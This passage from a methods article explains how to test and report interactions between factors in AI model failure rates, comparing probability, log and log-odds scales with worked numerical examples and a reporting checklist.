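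With only two factors, though, this approach can hide any removable interaction. If both factors raise the failure rate and no rate is zero, taking the logarithm of the rates or raising them to some power always makes the effects add. An analyst who searches for that transformation will report no interaction however the model behaved, because the experiment has only one interaction and the transformation is chosen to remove it.

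The resulting scale may also predict badly. In the database example, using log-odds removes the interaction, and so does raising each failure rate to the power of about 0.064. Both scales fit the four cells equally well, but if a third condition of the same strength is added, the log-odds scale predicts a failure rate of 59% and the power scale predicts 82%.

In their 2007 review, Berrington de González and Cox call interpretability "the overriding concern" when choosing a scale. They write that a cube root might remove an interaction but would be a poor basis for interpretation unless the outcome represented a volume.

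Choosing a scale to remove interactions is much more convincing with many factors. If a single power transformation removes all 26 interactions among five factors, at least 25 of them have disappeared without being fitted. An analyst can also choose the scale using some cells and test it on others.

### Testing scales by prediction

A test of competing scales starts with a short list of scales, chosen before anyone sees the results. The tester fits an additive model on each scale to the cells with few factors and uses it to predict the cells with more factors. The tester then converts every prediction to a probability before comparing it with the observed failures, because an error of 0.5 in log-odds cannot be compared directly with an error of five percentage points.

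The following table does this for the five-factor example. Each model is fitted by least squares to the exact failure rates of the 16 cells with at most two factors.

| Factors present | True failure rate | Predicted by adding probabilities | Predicted by adding log failure probabilities | Predicted by adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 0.8% | 12.9% | 11.5% |
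| 5 | 43.7% | 1.0% | 77% | 43.7% |

The test works well only at the bottom of the table. If the tester holds out only the cells with three factors, the true rate is nearly four times the prediction from adding probabilities, but the error looks acceptable when reported as 1.5 percentage points. The two logarithmic scales give almost the same prediction for those cells and differ clearly only when all five factors are present.

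Held-out tests generally have this weakness when the held-out rates are near 0% or 100%. Asiaee and colleagues observe that their additive and more flexible models predict similar values at the lowest and highest doses, where there is little room for the drugs to interact. They also hid 20% of the interior measurements in 200 drug experiments and used the flexible model to predict them, with a typical error of about four percentage points. Because that model allows interactions, the result doesn't show that effects add in log-odds.

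When failure rates are near zero, it helps to score predictions by likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed counts. With 100 runs in each of the ten three-factor cells, there should be about 21 failures in total, whereas adding probabilities predicts about 6. The likelihood of data like these would be more than 100,000 times higher under the log-odds model than under the plain probability model. Distinguishing log-odds from log failure probability would still require cells with intermediate failure rates.

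The tester also needs enough failures in the cells used for fitting. The table uses exact rates, but 100 runs per cell would produce only about four failures, too few to predict much on any scale. The tester would have to run those cells many more times or include some three-factor cells in the fit.

### What to report

A short procedure would let readers check most claims about interactions in failure rates.

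1. **Name the scale in advance, with the reason for it.** The plan should also fix how the analysis averages over prompts. *AfriSyCo* (2026), which tests how models respond to suggested false answers in African languages, committed in advance to averaging each effect over three prompt wordings within a case and then over 1,415 cases.
2. **Give the number of failures and runs in every cell.** Ratios within each row are not enough, because they leave out the differences between rows. Readers also need to know which runs share a test item. An and colleagues, for example, adjusted their standard errors because they asked each question under many prompts.
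3. **Report the interaction on at least two scales, with its uncertainty.** One of them should be probability.
4. **Check each factor for a reversal of direction.** This requires its effect at every setting of the other factors, with a confidence interval for each effect.
5. **State exactly what the experiment shows about conjunctions.** The report should say whether it claims an interaction, a necessary condition or a joint cause.

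The third step matters even when there is no evidence of an interaction on the first scale. Romanou and colleagues tested in log-odds whether larger models have a smaller gap between their accuracy in English and in other languages, and found no reliable evidence that they do. But if the log-odds gap stays constant, their fitted model implies that a tenfold increase in model size shrinks the gap on a typical question from 9.2 to 7.4 percentage points (assuming their logarithms are natural). So whether the gap is smaller for larger models depends partly on the scale.

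Suppose the database experiment had 1,000 runs per cell, with 10 failures under neither condition, 50 under each condition alone and 215 under both. The interaction is 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.3 to 15.7. In log-odds the estimate is zero, but the interval runs from −0.76 to +0.76, so the data are compatible with an interaction that halves or doubles the odds. Each condition raises the failure rate whether or not the other is present, so neither effect reverses.

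The report could also claim a joint cause, because the estimated minimum of 11.5% now has a one-sided 95% lower limit of 8.8%. It should not claim that deletions require both conditions, because 110 of the 325 failures occurred when at least one condition was missing.
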